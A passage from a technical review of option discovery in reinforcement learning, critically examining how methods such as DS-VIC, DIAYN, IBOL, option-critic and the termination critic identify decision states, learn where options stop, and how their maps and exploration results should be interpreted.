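The workshop agent sees the whole grid, but the DS-VIC agent sees only nearby cells, so it uses a recurrent network to remember what it has seen during the episode. This memory could let it avoid most of the penalty. Suppose the agent steps left at the start under one option and right under the other. If its policy could use the memory at every later junction, it could infer the option from that first step and turn accordingly, even with no information about the option in the code. The penalty would then fall almost entirely on the first step.

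To prevent this, Modhe and colleagues give the memory only to the encoder. The policy receives the current view and the code, so any information about the option has to reach it through the code, where the penalty applies.

However, the agent now also pays for remembering things that have nothing to do with its option. If o is the current view and H the agent's memory of earlier ones, the average charge in view o has three parts:

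I(Ω;Z|o) + I(H;Z|o,Ω) + D(ē(·|o) ‖ m),

where ē is now the average code for that view. The middle part is what the code tells the policy about the past once the option is known. Take two places that look the same to the agent, where every option turns left in one and right in the other. The option makes no difference, but the policy can't tell the places apart from the view alone, so the code has to do it. Both places could then appear on the map as decision states when they are really places where the agent needs its memory. Lookalike places are common in these grids, especially when the agent sees only a window of three cells by three.

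The upper bound may also no longer hold. Its proof assumes the state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next, but a network's memory of earlier views may leave some of that out.

### Getting options to form

An untrained agent ends up in much the same places whatever its option, so the guessing network performs near chance and the agent gets almost no reward for using the option. But it can avoid the penalty immediately by ignoring the option. The guessing network then has nothing to learn from, so the agent keeps ignoring the option.

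This is probably why Modhe and colleagues had trouble when they trained on both terms from the start. In both papers they set β to zero for about 8,000 episodes, then raise it steadily over another 8,000 or so. The options therefore form while there is no penalty for using them, and the penalty only modifies existing behaviour. In the corridor with two lanes, where early and late decisions incur the same penalty, the final map may depend on habits the agent formed before the penalty began.

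A large number of options makes the beginning of training even harder. Modhe and colleagues follow *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) in starting with a few options, in their case two, and adding more as the agent masters them. Whenever the guessing network gives the right option a probability above 0.75, the number of options K grows to 1.5K + 1, rounded down, with a maximum of 32. The agent goes from 2 options to 4, 7, 11, 17, 26 and finally 32.

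Modhe and colleagues report that the agent learns only a few options that the network can tell apart, while the rest lead to the same end states. For later experiments, they keep the version of the agent whose options the network recognises most reliably, which they can identify without any outside reward.

### What people still have to supply

The agent learns its options without outside reward, but the researchers still make several choices that affect which decision states it finds.

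The choice of input to the guessing network matters most. Modhe and colleagues first tried giving it the agent's final view, which included a compass reading. One agent learned four options, one for each direction it could face, and carried them out by turning on the spot. The network could recognise each option perfectly, so the agent earned the reward without going anywhere. In the main experiments, the network therefore receives the agent's true coordinates from the simulator, which the agent's policy never sees. Modhe and colleagues consider this reasonable because a robot could get its position from a mapping routine, and because their agent always trains in a single environment, whose layout it could learn.

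Supplying coordinates takes a designer much less work than listing goals. But it makes the agent count differences in location and not direction, which determines in advance what kinds of decision the map can show. With the compass reading, the decision states would have been the places where the agent chose which way to face.

The researcher also has to choose β. Modhe and colleagues tried values from 0.1 down to 0.000001 and compared them by how well the resulting decision states helped a new agent reach rewarded goals in other mazes. A researcher with no such task would need another way to choose, perhaps by looking at the maps. But then a map that matched intuition would no longer be independent evidence.

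The length of an option also limits which states can be decision states. The workshop paper's options last eight steps, so a junction nine steps from the start can never be one, however important it would be on a longer journey. Gregor and colleagues define options more flexibly, with a special action that ends the option, but in their first grid world they instead ended each option with a probability of 5% at every step. The workshop paper also starts every run from the same cell, because random starts blurred its maps.

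### Guessing from every state: DIAYN

*Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* describes VIC as one case of a general template. Methods that fit this template differ in which part of the run the guessing network receives as input and in what else they reward or penalise. These choices affect whether an agent has clear decision states.

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, a method known as DIAYN, have the network guess the option from every state along the way. Their agent maximises

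I(Ω;S) + H(A|S) − I(Ω;A|S).

Option information appears here with a minus sign, as in DS-VIC, but it has a fixed weight of 1 and the program never measures it. The last two terms sum to H(A|S,Ω), the uncertainty about the action once the option is known, so the agent gets a small bonus for acting randomly within each option. At a fork where each option always takes its own side, the agent gets no bonus. If each option takes the other side 20% of the time, the bonus is 0.72 bits. DIAYN has no encoder like DS-VIC's, so it does not produce a map of its own.

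Eysenbach and colleagues include these terms so that options differ in the states they visit, not only in their actions. An observer can't tell how hard a robot arm is gripping a cup if the cup doesn't move. Random actions also help spread the options out, since two options that stay close together would often reach the same states and become hard to tell apart.

Under VIC, two options can share a route without losing reward as long as their end states differ. DIAYN guesses the option from every state, so the agent gets little reward for any step where the network can't tell the options apart, and it benefits from separating them early. In the corridor with two lanes, DIAYN would favour choosing a lane at the first step. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that in grid worlds the best solution divides the states evenly among the options. Options can still share a route when the layout requires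 it. In one experiment, the agent starts in a narrow hallway that opens into a large room. Its options go down the hallway together and separate in the room, because the later rewards make up for the low rewards in the hallway.

Modhe and colleagues point out that their upper bound doesn't carry over to DIAYN. If an agent makes a 1-bit choice at a fork and then walks ten steps along the chosen corridor, each of those ten states reveals the option. The information the network can gain from them therefore adds up to 10 bits, while the summed option information is still 1 bit. They conclude that the weight β has no principled justification in DIAYN. To compare the two methods, they had to add their own encoder to DIAYN, so their comparison is with a modified version.

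Like DIAYN, DS-VIC keeps every option equally likely throughout training. Gregor and colleagues also let the agent learn how often to choose each option. When Eysenbach and colleagues tried this with a simulated running robot, the agent chose the options that were already easy to distinguish more often, so those options got more of the training, and the agent soon used only a handful.

### Rewarding option information: IBOL

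Kim, Park and Kim (2021), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery with Bottleneck Option Learning*, whose method is called IBOL, reverse the treatment of option information. Their agents are simulated robots with many joints. A low-level controller, trained beforehand, moves the robot in whatever direction of change a higher-level policy requests, and a new request G_t comes every ten steps. The higher-level policy first produces a run. An encoder then compresses the sequence of states in that run, S_{0:T}, into a short list of numbers Ω, which serves as the option, and another policy learns to reproduce the requests from those numbers. The objective is the average over time of

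I(Ω;G_t|S_t) − β I(Ω;S_{0:T}).

The requests take the place of actions, so I(Ω;G_t|S_t) is a form of option information. DS-VIC penalises this information, whereas IBOL rewards it in every state. IBOL instead penalises information that the option retains about the sequence of states beyond what is needed to predict the requests. This objective does not encourage options to behave alike when they can, so a map of option information for an IBOL agent would probably have few corridor states.

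Kim and colleagues also aim for interpretable options, but look for interpretability in the numbers that make up each option. Ideally, each number controls one aspect of the behaviour, so changing it changes the robot's path simply and predictably. They too compare the encoder's output with a fixed normal distribution, and they correctly derive the resulting penalty as an upper bound. The gap in this bound is the same kind of divergence that can make a corridor look important in DS-VIC, but it is useful in IBOL because part of it measures how much the option's numbers depend on one another. Reducing the gap therefore encourages the encoder to keep them separate.

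To test this, Kim and colleagues gave each option two numbers and measured how much information each carried about the robot's final position that the other did not. On four simulated robots, IBOL did better than DIAYN and two similar methods, all of which used the same low-level controller. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether the numbers matched aspects of movement a person would recognise. If the robot can move equally well in every direction, there are infinitely many equally good ways to describe its movement with two numbers, and without supervision an agent has no reason to choose the one a person would.

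## What the reward-free experiments found

Modhe and colleagues began with an empty grid of 5 by 5 cells. The agent started in the centre, had two options and stopped after eight steps, which was more than enough to reach any cell. After training, the two options ended in opposite halves of the grid, so the end state identified the option and the empowerment was the full 1 bit. The decision states formed a vertical line between the halves, and cells near the end states had low scores. This fits the theory, because the agent has to go one way or the other from the middle, and after that its position shows which way it went.

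An empty room, however, has no junctions. Nothing in a square room with a central start favours a vertical line over a horizontal one, so the line's direction must come from the options this agent happened to learn. The workshop paper starts from the premise that decision states can exist in an environment whatever the agent's goals are, as crossings in a maze do, and its conclusion calls them "inherently present". The empty grid is good evidence that the method can find where two options diverge, but it can't show that the method finds decision states inherent in the environment, because this room has none.

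The scores near the end states should also be interpreted with caution. The map weights both options equally in every cell, even though an agent following the option that ends on the right has no reason to visit the far left. Part of the score in a far-left cell therefore comes from the encoder's output for a combination of cell and option that rarely or never occurred in training.

In the other small grid, a corridor one cell wide opens into an empty room, and the agent starts at the room's entrance. Modhe and colleagues struggled to get reasonable behaviour with only a few options, so they used 32. Although there were more options than cells, the end states were concentrated in the bottom half of the room. The highest scores were near the mouth of the corridor and along a horizontal line between the top and bottom halves.

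The researchers interpret this line as the place where the agent chooses a half. But if most options finish in the bottom half, most make the same choice, and a turn that only a few options take adds little to an average score. The line could also be where options bound for different cells in the bottom half begin to separate, or the codes there may lie far from the fixed normal distribution for reasons unrelated to the option.

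The mouth of the corridor raises a different problem because the agent starts there. A cell can score high because the walls force a choice on the agent, or only because every run begins in that cell and the options have to diverge somewhere. In the empty grid, too, the agent starts in the middle, where the decision states are. Starting the agent elsewhere would help separate the two explanations.

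### Why random starts blurred the maps

Modhe and colleagues tried starting the agent in a random cell. The resulting maps were smooth and nearly uniform, which made the decision states hard to interpret, so they went back to a single starting cell.

A uniform map may have been correct. Suppose the agent in the empty grid has one option for ending on the left and one for ending on the right, and a run can start anywhere. An agent that starts on either side has to stay there under one option and leave under the other, so its option affects its actions from the start. It can't put off the decision by always walking to the middle first, because it has no memory and reacts only to its current cell. If it chose left in the middle and walked back, it would reach a cell where its policy would send it to the middle again. Its option therefore has to influence its actions over most of the grid, which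 makes nearly every cell a decision state.

With a fixed start, the agent reaches the left side only under the left-hand option. It therefore needs no information about its option there, and the vertical line stays clear.

The fixed start also limits the agent, which never learns to begin an option outside the starting cell, according to a footnote in the workshop paper. Under call-and-return, each option begins where the last one stopped, so the agent with the clearest map could not reliably carry out two options in a row.

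### Four rooms, a maze and the size of the penalty

The larger maps are from *DS-VIC*, which changed considerably after its October 2019 version. Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2020) published the peer-reviewed version as *IR-VIC*. The online text, *IR-VIC* (2019), has the date of its first version, but its final version is from January 2021.

In these experiments the agent moves through a grid of four rooms and a maze. Each option lasts 30 steps and runs start in random places, so a cell can no longer be bright just because every run starts there. Random starts blurred the map of the empty grid, but they need not blur a map of a maze, because an agent that starts in a dead end has to take the same path to the first junction under every option that ends somewhere else. This agent also has a memory, so it can tell whether it has already passed a junction. *IR-VIC* treats the states with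 the most option information as subgoals.

β, the weight of the information penalty, determines which states those are. In theory, a choice is worth keeping if it adds more empowerment than β times the option information it uses. At a clean fork, the choice adds 1 bit of empowerment and uses 1 bit of option information, so it is worth keeping until β reaches 1. If random pushes further along the route erase half of the information before the run ends, the choice adds only 0.5 bits for the same 1 bit of option information, and the agent does better without it once β passes 0.5. Raising β should therefore remove the least effective choices first and leave those that reliably affect the end state.

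The two versions of the paper differ on what happens when β reaches 1. *DS-VIC* says that every state becomes a decision state, while *IR-VIC* says that option information can fall to zero everywhere, leaving no decision states.

The heatmaps can't settle this, because the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. The usual way to do so is

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

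Three cells that score 0.02, 0.46 and 0.90 bits become 0, 0.5 and 1 after rescaling. So do three cells that score 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.0005 bits. The two maps look identical, even though the option strongly influences the action in the brightest cell of the first and has practically no influence anywhere in the second. If all the scores are equal, the formula divides zero by zero, and the colour depends on the plotting program. A uniformly bright map could therefore mean that there is a full bit of option information in every state or none in any.

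The theory supports the later version. When β is 1 or more, an agent can't do better than ignore its option, and one that does so has no option information. But training can fall short of the best solution, so the theory doesn't prove what happened in these experiments. A colour scale in bits would show what happened. The guessing network's success rate at β = 1 would also help, because if it recognised options better than chance, the options must still have influenced some actions.

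Rescaling also makes it risky to compare maps. The brightest cell in each map always scores 1, however little its options differ, so a weak junction in one maze can look as important as a strong one in another. A reader can use a rescaled map to rank its cells, but not to decide whether any of them counts as a decision state.

### Mountain Car

The group also tried the method on Mountain Car, a standard non-grid task in which a car in a valley has too weak an engine to drive straight up the slope, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. A state consists of the car's position and velocity. With eight options, the decision states appeared where the paths of different options cross and where the velocity is close to zero.

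High scores at crossings follow almost directly from the definition. The car's motion is deterministic, so if two runs reach the same position and velocity and then separate, the agent must have pushed differently. Where only one option passes through a state, there is no other behaviour to compare it with. The result is a useful check that the calculation still works when states are continuous, but it is little evidence of how people would understand the options. A crossing here is a combination of position and velocity, not a place someone could point to on the hillside.

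The high scores at low speeds are harder to predict from the definition. One push hardly changes where a fast-moving car goes next, so the agent gains little by letting its option decide, but the same push matters more when the car is almost still. In the standard version of the task, though, the car also starts at rest, so some of the high scores may occur because runs begin in those states, as at the mouth of the corridor.

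### Using the scores to explore

Modhe and colleagues also tested whether the scores help a new agent find rewards in unfamiliar mazes. They used the same kind of bonus as InfoBot, proportional to a state's score divided by the square root of its visit count. The new agent has a goal but no option, so the score is C(s), the encoder's average charge over all options. A junction that scores 0.9 gives the same bonus on its 81st visit as a corridor cell that scores 0.1 gives on its first. The agent therefore keeps returning to junctions for longer, which gives it more chances to take turns it hasn't tried.

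The hardest test in *IR-VIC* was a series of six large rooms.

| What the bonus is based on | Success in six large rooms |
|---|---|
| Option information, learned without reward | 92.9% |
| Goal information, learned with reward (InfoBot) | 90.9% |
| Visit counts alone | 86.8% |
| An encoder with random weights | 79.5% |
| Option information from the modified DIAYN | 0.1% |

The random encoder provides a comparison in which the scores contain nothing learned. It did worse than visit counts alone, so multiplying the count by an arbitrary number hurts performance. The trained encoder did 13.4 points better than the random one, which is good evidence that its pattern of scores contains something useful about mazes.

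The advantage over InfoBot is only 2 points. If the tests were independent, each method would need about 1,500 of them for this gap to be twice its standard error, and differences between training runs add uncertainty. The researchers also chose β by how well the resulting scores helped in transfer, which gave them several chances at a good result. Still, matching InfoBot without goals or rewards is an achievement.

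The modified DIAYN's result is strange because its scores worked less well than random scores, which led to success in about four mazes out of five. Its scores may have been close to zero everywhere, which would leave the new agent with almost no bonus and so no reason to explore. Or they may have been so high in some states that the agent collected the bonus there and neglected the goal. The success rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and neither would show that DIAYN's options are harder to understand.

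The results for five smaller rooms are less favourable, and they changed a great deal between versions. In October 2019 the group's method succeeded 71.1% of the time and visit counts 71.4%. In the final version the figures are 99.4% and 99.7%. Both rose by 28.3 points, so the method still trailed visit counts by 0.3 points. The group had changed the evaluation mazes, and the final version tests every method on fixed layouts. Visit counts use no option information, so the identical increase probably comes from the new evaluation or training set-up and not from better decision states.

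Goyal and colleagues had reported that visit counts failed completely in mazes of five rooms, while InfoBot's bonus succeeded 85% of the time. In *IR-VIC*, however, InfoBot succeeded 79.1% of the time and visit counts nearly 100%. The InfoBot paper's apparently strong evidence for decision states therefore depended heavily on how the researchers implemented, trained or tested visit counts. Tracing the difference would require the code for both papers, but as of May 2024 the *IR-VIC* repository (nirbhayjm/irvic) still had a notice that the code would be available soon.

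The room sizes may explain why the bonus helped in one test and not in the other. A small room has few cells, so an agent drawn to the cells it has visited least will soon find the door. In a large room, the same agent can spend a long time on cells that lead nowhere, so a bonus that favours some cells over others can help more. If so, decision states would be useful for exploration mainly when the space between them is large. But two maze sizes are too few to establish this, particularly because the number of rooms also changed.

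These success rates don't measure how well a person can interpret the agent. An agent guided by the random encoder's meaningless map still reached the goal in 79.5% of mazes, and visit counts, which don't identify decision states, gave the best result in five rooms. A trained encoder could also help exploration by giving high scores to places that no one would call a decision, such as lookalike spots where the agent needs its memory. Conversely, a map that marks the same junctions a person would mark may bring no advantage in a maze small enough to search without it.

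### From interpretable states to useful subgoals

The group's claims about interpretability changed over the same period. In the abstract of the 2019 workshop paper, Modhe and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that identifying decision states would make an agent's behaviour more interpretable by "exposing clearly what the underlying options correspond to". Two sentences later, they report that the method learns "interpretable decision states".

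A decision state is interpretable if a person looking at the map can see why the agent has to choose there, while an option is interpretable if a person can tell what it does. The vertical line in the empty grid meets the first standard because anyone can see that it divides the room, but it doesn't show which option goes left. That information comes from a separate map of end states, which a researcher could draw for any set of options without calculating option information.

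The abstract of *DS-VIC* calls the decision states "often interpretable". This is more cautious than the workshop paper's result, and it concerns only the states. The maps were judged by eye, so "often" is not based on a measured proportion.

The claim that the decision states are interpretable is missing from the abstract of the peer-reviewed paper. Modhe and colleagues instead describe "sub-goals useful for exploration", and the title also refers to subgoals rather than decision states. The calculation is essentially the same, but a subgoal only has to be useful to an agent, while an interpretable decision state has to make sense to a person. The success rates in the mazes are evidence about usefulness. The researchers may have dropped the claim simply because they wanted the paper to rest on what they had measured, so its absence doesn't mean that they had found their maps unreadable.

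The workshop paper listed two next steps: larger mazes with more options, and transfer to tasks with goals. The group later worked on both, neither of which required interpreting an option.

The workshop paper also made the original intuition difficult to test by averaging decision states over all the options. Modhe and colleagues considered mapping each option's decision states separately, but they expected that states on which the options agree would be more likely to reflect the structure of the environment. Averaging is sensible for finding junctions that will help another agent, but it can hide the rare turns from which a person could tell what option 17 does.

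## How options learn where to stop

In the experiments of Modhe and colleagues, every option stops after a fixed number of steps, so its end state depends partly on the step limit. An agent can instead learn each option's termination condition. The states where options end might then show where the agent makes a new choice, without any calculation of option information. This depends on what the training rewards, and the main methods reward quite different things.

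### Stopping when another option is worth more

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced option-critic, the best-known method of this kind. The designer chooses only the number of options. The agent learns each option's policy and termination condition, together with the high-level policy, from the task reward.

Let Q(s,ω) be the future reward the agent can expect in state s if it carries on with option ω, and let V(s) be what it can expect if it chooses again, averaged over the options it might pick. The difference is the option's advantage:

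A(s,ω) = Q(s,ω) − V(s).

The termination gradient theorem gives the effect on expected reward J of a small change in the parameters ϑ of the termination condition:

∂J/∂ϑ = −Σ μ(s,ω) (∂β_ω(s)/∂ϑ) A(s,ω).

The sum runs over all states and options, and μ(s,ω) measures how often the agent arrives in s while following ω, with later arrivals counting for less. Because of the minus sign, training raises the probability of stopping where the advantage is negative and lowers it where the advantage is positive. Suppose an agent is in a hallway, following an option worth 0.6, while another option is worth 0.8 and the high-level policy picks each half the time. Choosing again is worth 0.7, so the current option has an advantage of −0.1 and becomes more likely to stop there. Sutton and colleagues used the same test to interrupt options, but here the agent gradually builds it into the option.

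Bacon and colleagues tried the method in the grid of four rooms, where a move failed one time in three. Whether the agent had four options or eight, the options were more likely to stop near the doorways, although nobody had told the agent about doorways. In the submarine game Seaquest, Bacon and colleagues found an agent with only two options easy to interpret, because one option moved the submarine up and the other moved it down.

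However, the rule compares the options' values rather than their actions. In the maze with four ends, suppose the reward is in the far-right dead end and the agent is walking down the first corridor under the option for the far-left one. Every option walks forward there, so no cell of the corridor is a decision state. Yet the current option has a negative advantage because it will later turn the wrong way, so training makes it more likely to stop at every cell of the corridor. This effect disappears only if the option reliably stops at the junction, where the agent can still choose the correct turn. Conversely, if two options turn different ways at a junction but have equal value, training doesn't make either more likely to stop there.

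### Options that shrink and options that take over

Option-critic often fails by shrinking its options until they stop at every step, or by using one option for the whole task.

Shrinking is easiest to see when the high-level policy always picks the option with the highest value. V(s) is then the value of the best option, so no option can have a positive advantage, and training can raise the probability of stopping but never lower it. Suppose two options both have a true value of 0.7, but the agent's estimates vary by 0.01. The current option's probability of stopping rises whenever it looks slightly worse than the other, and doesn't change when it looks slightly better. Bacon and colleagues expected options to shrink, since an agent can solve any Markov decision process with single actions. As a remedy, they added 0.01 to the advantage, so that an option stops only if choosing again is better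 by more than that margin. *The Termination Critic* and later work still report the problem, and Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, start from the problem of options that stop at nearly every step. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) turns the margin into a penalty for stopping, called a deliberation cost.

One option can take over when V(s) is an average over several options, because the best option then has a positive advantage and becomes less likely to stop. *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic* (Kamat and Precup, 2020) adds that the rule suppresses a worse option before the agent has explored it properly, so only the leading option improves. In *Diverse Exploration via InfoMax Options* (Kanagawa and Kaneko, 2020), an option-critic agent rolling a simulated ball through four rooms had four options but reached the goal with just one of them, which never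 stopped anywhere.

Options that stop at every step are little help in interpreting an agent, because they stop in corridors as well as at junctions. A single option that runs from start to finish doesn't help much either, because its label never changes and the agent is effectively acting without options.

Options can shrink without hurting performance, which makes the shrinking easy to miss. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, prove that the stopping rule option-critic moves toward is equivalent to stopping at every step, provided that the agent uses the same values to stop and to choose. They also compared learned stopping with forced stopping at every step in a version of the four-room grid where the best policy is the shortest path. The average numbers of steps to reach the goal, with learned and forced stopping respectively, were 962.5 and 963.2 with one option; 821.4 and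 822.3 with two; 377.2 and 384.4 with four; and 117.4 and 122.5 with eight. More options helped about as much when every option lasted only one step, so the improvement is not evidence that the agents had learned meaningful stretches of behaviour.

Liu and Jing explain the benefit of extra options differently. Under the original settings, an option's policy settles on the first action that looks good in a state and then stops learning there. This left a typical option with the wrong action in about three fifths of the states. Adding options helps because they are rarely all wrong in the same state. The share of states where every option was wrong fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight.

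Training can also make an ordinary cell look like a decision state. If four equally likely options happened to end up always taking a different action from one another in the middle of a room, that cell would have an option information of 2 bits, the same as a perfect four-way crossroads. Most of this evidence comes from one small grid, and Liu and Jing found no consistent effect of learned stopping with neural networks.

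### Ending somewhere predictable

In *The Termination Critic*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues take reward out of the stopping rule altogether. The options' policies still learn from reward, but each termination condition learns to make the option's end state predictable. For an option o with end state X_f, training minimises

H(X_f|o),

the entropy of the end states over all the places where the option starts. An option that stops equally often in eight different cells has an entropy of 3 bits, and one that always stops in the same cell has an entropy of 0. Including all the starting places matters. If an option always stops one step east of where it began, its end is certain for each start but different for every start. With eight equally likely starting cells, it still costs 3 bits.

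To reduce this entropy, the program has to know how a change in the probability of stopping in one state affects where runs end. Let P(f|s) be the probability that an option starting in s stops in f, and let ℓ(x) = log[β(x)/(1 − β(x))], which rises and falls with the probability of stopping in x. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that

∇P(f|s) = Σ_x P(x|s) ∇ℓ(x) (1[x = f] − P(f|x)),

where ∇ stands for the change with the parameters, and 1[x = f] is 1 if x is the state f and 0 otherwise. The bracket is never negative when x is f, so stopping more readily in f makes f a more common end. For any other state x, the bracket is −P(f|x), so stopping in x takes runs away from f, and takes away more of them if they would otherwise have been likely to end there. Suppose an option passes cell A, where it stops half the time, and otherwise goes on to cell B, where it practically always stops. Raising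 ℓ(A) changes the probability of ending in B at a rate of 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25. To make the option end in B more often, training has to lower the probability of stopping in A.

The program applies this to the entropy one run at a time. Suppose a run starts in s, passes through x and stops in f. Training then changes ℓ(x) in proportion to

β(x) [log P̄(x) − log P̄(f) + 1 − P(f|s)P̄(x)/(P̄(f)P(x|s))],

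where P̄ is the probability of each end state averaged over the starting states. The first two terms compare how often the option ends in x with how often it ends in f. The rest corrects for the starting state, and it cancels to zero if the option always starts in the same place. If 40% of such an option's runs end in x and 10% end in f, the bracket is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the option becomes more likely to stop in x next time. Common end states therefore become more common until one of them, or a small group, has nearly all the stops.

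Harutyunyan and colleagues first checked this in a tiny environment with three states, one of which was visited most often. The option learned to stop only in that state, unless its initial probability of stopping there was very low. They then used the four-room grid with a goal that moved among eight locations. The learned options mostly stopped in tight regions, though not always in a single one. Option-critic with a deliberation cost tended to produce options whose probability of stopping was close to 0 or 1 everywhere. The new method also learned the task better.

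A separate test measured how much various sets of four options sped up planning towards every possible goal in the grid. Planning was generally faster when it was easier to predict where the options would end. The learned options did about as well as the better sets aimed at randomly chosen cells, so a definite end state evidently helps planning even when the location isn't special.

Harutyunyan and colleagues call their options "intuitively meaningful". Their evidence is a picture of four options, whose policies and stopping regions are much tidier than those from option-critic. They did not ask anyone to name the options or predict what they would do. Kanagawa and Kaneko report that they could not reliably reproduce the method's results with their own implementation, and they left it out of their comparisons. Still, if an option nearly always stops in the same small region, a person who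 has watched it a few times should be able to predict its end state, which is one thing a reader might want.

### A dead end is as predictable as a junction

A predictable end doesn't show where the agent had a choice. In the maze with four ends, an option has an entropy of 0 whether it always stops at the same dead end, always at the first junction, or always halfway along the same corridor. The entropy is calculated for each option separately, so it can't identify the states where several options differ. All the options could even stop in the same cell and each would still have an entropy of 0, although the stopping point would give no information about which option had been running.

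The preference for busy states doesn't solve this. Every run in the maze crosses the first junction and every cell of the first corridor, so the junction has no advantage over a corridor cell. In a grid of rooms, many routes share the doorways, so options may well stop there. But in van Dijk's grids, the agent needed the most information about its goal in front of the doorways, and had usually committed to a route by the time it was in one.

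Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that a program could also reward variety between options by maximising

I(X_f;O) = H(X_f) − H(X_f|O),

which is high when each option has a predictable end and the ends differ. They kept only the second part for simplicity.

### Pushing the ends apart

Kanagawa and Kaneko include both parts, calculated separately for each starting state. Their method, the InfoMax Option Critic, which an earlier version of the paper named the InfoMax Termination Critic, maximises the mutual information between the option and its end state once the start is known. This is the empowerment that variational intrinsic control uses to train the options' policies, but here it trains their termination conditions. As in that method, a network guesses the option o from the start and the end. For a run that starts in s, passes through x and stops in f, training changes ℓ(x) in proportion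 to

β(x) [log p(o|s,x) − log p(o|s,f)].

An option thus becomes more likely to stop in x if stopping there would have identified it better than stopping in f did.

In the four-end maze, this moves stops away from the junctions. Suppose the four options are equally likely, and options that share a cell are equally likely to stop there. The network can then give the right option a probability of only 1/4 in the first corridor and at the first junction, 1/2 between the junctions and at the second one, and 1 in the last corridor. For a run that ended in a dead end, the bracket is therefore −2 bits up to and including the first junction, −1 bit from there up to and including the second, and 0 after that. Training discourages an option from stopping until its path has separated from all the others, but it doesn't favor any particular stopping point in the last corridor. The stops are informative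 about which option was running because they lie beyond the decision states.

Kanagawa and Kaneko also reward the agent for option information in the states it visits, whereas Modhe and colleagues penalise that information. As with IBOL, this reward would probably leave few corridor states.

They tested the method in a four-room grid with two nearby goals worth 1 and a distant one worth 2. The agent found the distant goal in most of ten trials, while an agent without options never did. One of the method's four options mostly stopped in the rooms on the right and another in those on the left. With ordinary option-critic, three options had overlapping stopping regions and the fourth had none. The maps show the best of several trials, so they may make all the methods look better than they usually are. In the version with a rolling ball, the agent found the best goal in four trials out of five.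 Performance was similar with two, four and six options but clearly worse with eight, which is far fewer than the 32 that Modhe and colleagues used.

Kamat and Precup come closest to making options stop at decision states. They reward the agent when its options choose different actions in the same state, and they train each option to stop where this difference is larger than usual. If B(s) is the difference in state s, the termination condition maximises the average of β(s) D(s), where

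D(s) = (B(s) − mean of B) / (standard deviation of B),

over the states the agent has recently visited. Suppose the difference is 0.1 in three corridor cells and 0.9 at a junction. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so D is −0.58 in each corridor cell and 1.73 at the junction. The options become less likely to stop in the corridor and more likely to stop at the junction.

Subtracting the mean keeps the options from stopping everywhere, but it also means that some states nearly always count as different. D would be the same if the differences were a thousandth of the size, just as rescaling hid the strength of the decision states in the heatmaps of Modhe and colleagues. Kamat and Precup describe B as a divergence, but their notation suggests a cross-entropy, which is the divergence plus the first option's own entropy. If B is a cross-entropy, it would be high in an open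 hall where both options move at random in the same way.

In the four-room grid, Kamat and Precup's options stopped around the hallways, as option-critic's did, and the agent recovered faster when the goal moved. In simulated robots with two options, both stayed in use, while under option-critic one dominated. The most relevant test for decision states is a T-shaped maze with a goal at each end of the crossbar. The options stopped along the stem, before the fork, and then a single option took the agent to its goal. Kamat and Precup find this intuitive because the choice between the goals is still open in the stem. But the choice is equally open in every cell of the stem, and the agent doesn't have to make it until the fork, where it has to turn. Since the agent is rewarded for making its options differ, it may have learned options that differ in places where the maze didn't require it. Kamat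 and Precup judged the options interpretable by looking at sample runs themselves.

### Four long options or six short ones

In the four-end maze, each of the four options runs from the start to a dead end and makes both turns on the way. A designer could instead split them at the junctions into six shorter options. Two would lead from the first junction to the next ones, and four would lead from there to the dead ends. The first corridor offers no choice, so the default policy can take the agent down it.

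The agent can reach the same places with either set of options, so reward alone gives little reason to prefer one. The Termination Critic's measure scores both sets the same, because each of the ten options ends in a single state and so has an entropy of 0. Kanagawa and Kaneko's measure scores the long options higher, at 2 bits per choice compared with 1 bit for the short ones. Only a rule like Kamat and Precup's, which encourages stopping where options act differently, favours the short options.

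| | Four long options | Six short options |
|---|---|---|
| Options to learn | 4 | 6 |
| Turns within each option | 2 | 1 |
| Choices recorded in one run | 1 | 2 |
| Information about the dead end from the first choice | 2 bits | 1 bit |

With the long options, the agent chooses at the start, but its choice has no visible effect until the first junction. A reader who sees only "option 3" has to look inside the option to find out where the agent turns. With the short options, the record might read "left, then right", and the agent makes each choice in the state where its behaviour changes. The option information is 1 bit at each junction in both cases, but with the short options it is visible in the list of choices.

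The short options also avoid repetition. A reader has to follow eight turns to understand the four long options, because each turn at the first junction appears in two of them, but only six turns to understand the six short options. In a maze with ten junctions on every route, there would be 1,024 long options with 10,240 turns in total, or 2,046 short options with one turn each. If someone blocked the left arm after the first junction, one short option would fail instead of two long ones.

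But short options give the reader more names to learn and more choices to follow in every run, ten instead of one in the larger maze. The reader also finds out later where the agent is going. Someone who knows what the long "option 3" means can predict the dead end before the agent takes a step, while the short option "left" rules out only half of the dead ends.

Cutting the options can also hide the agent's purpose. One agent might choose a dead end as its destination before setting out, then turn left to reach it. Another might turn left first and consider the next turn only at the second junction. Both would produce the record "left, then right", so a reader would have to examine the high-level policy to learn when each agent chose its destination.

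## Charging an agent for each decision

An agent that can stop its options without penalty has no reason to stop only where it matters. Several methods therefore subtract some reward for each decision. The agent should then decide only where the gain is larger than the penalty, and the states where it still decides should be the ones that matter. This resembles the information penalty, except that it applies per decision instead of per bit.

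### Paying to choose again

In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues justify the charge by the limits on an agent's computing time. They assume that following an option takes little computation, while choosing one may require slow planning. The agent therefore incurs a charge of η each time an option stops, even if it then picks the same option again, and no charge for continuing. Ignoring discounting, an option that continues with probability κ at each step incurs an average charge of η(1 − κ) per step. With η at 0.1, the average charge per step is 0.1 for options that last one step and 0.01 for options that last an average of ten steps.

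Option-critic makes an option more likely to stop wherever its advantage A(s,ω) is negative. The deliberation cost adds η to that advantage:

∂J/∂ϑ = −Σ μ(s,ω) (∂β_ω(s)/∂ϑ) [A(s,ω) + η].

If an option's advantage in a hallway is −0.1, adding a cost of 0.02 raises it to −0.08, and the option still learns to stop there. Adding a cost of 0.15 instead raises it to 0.05, so the option learns to continue.

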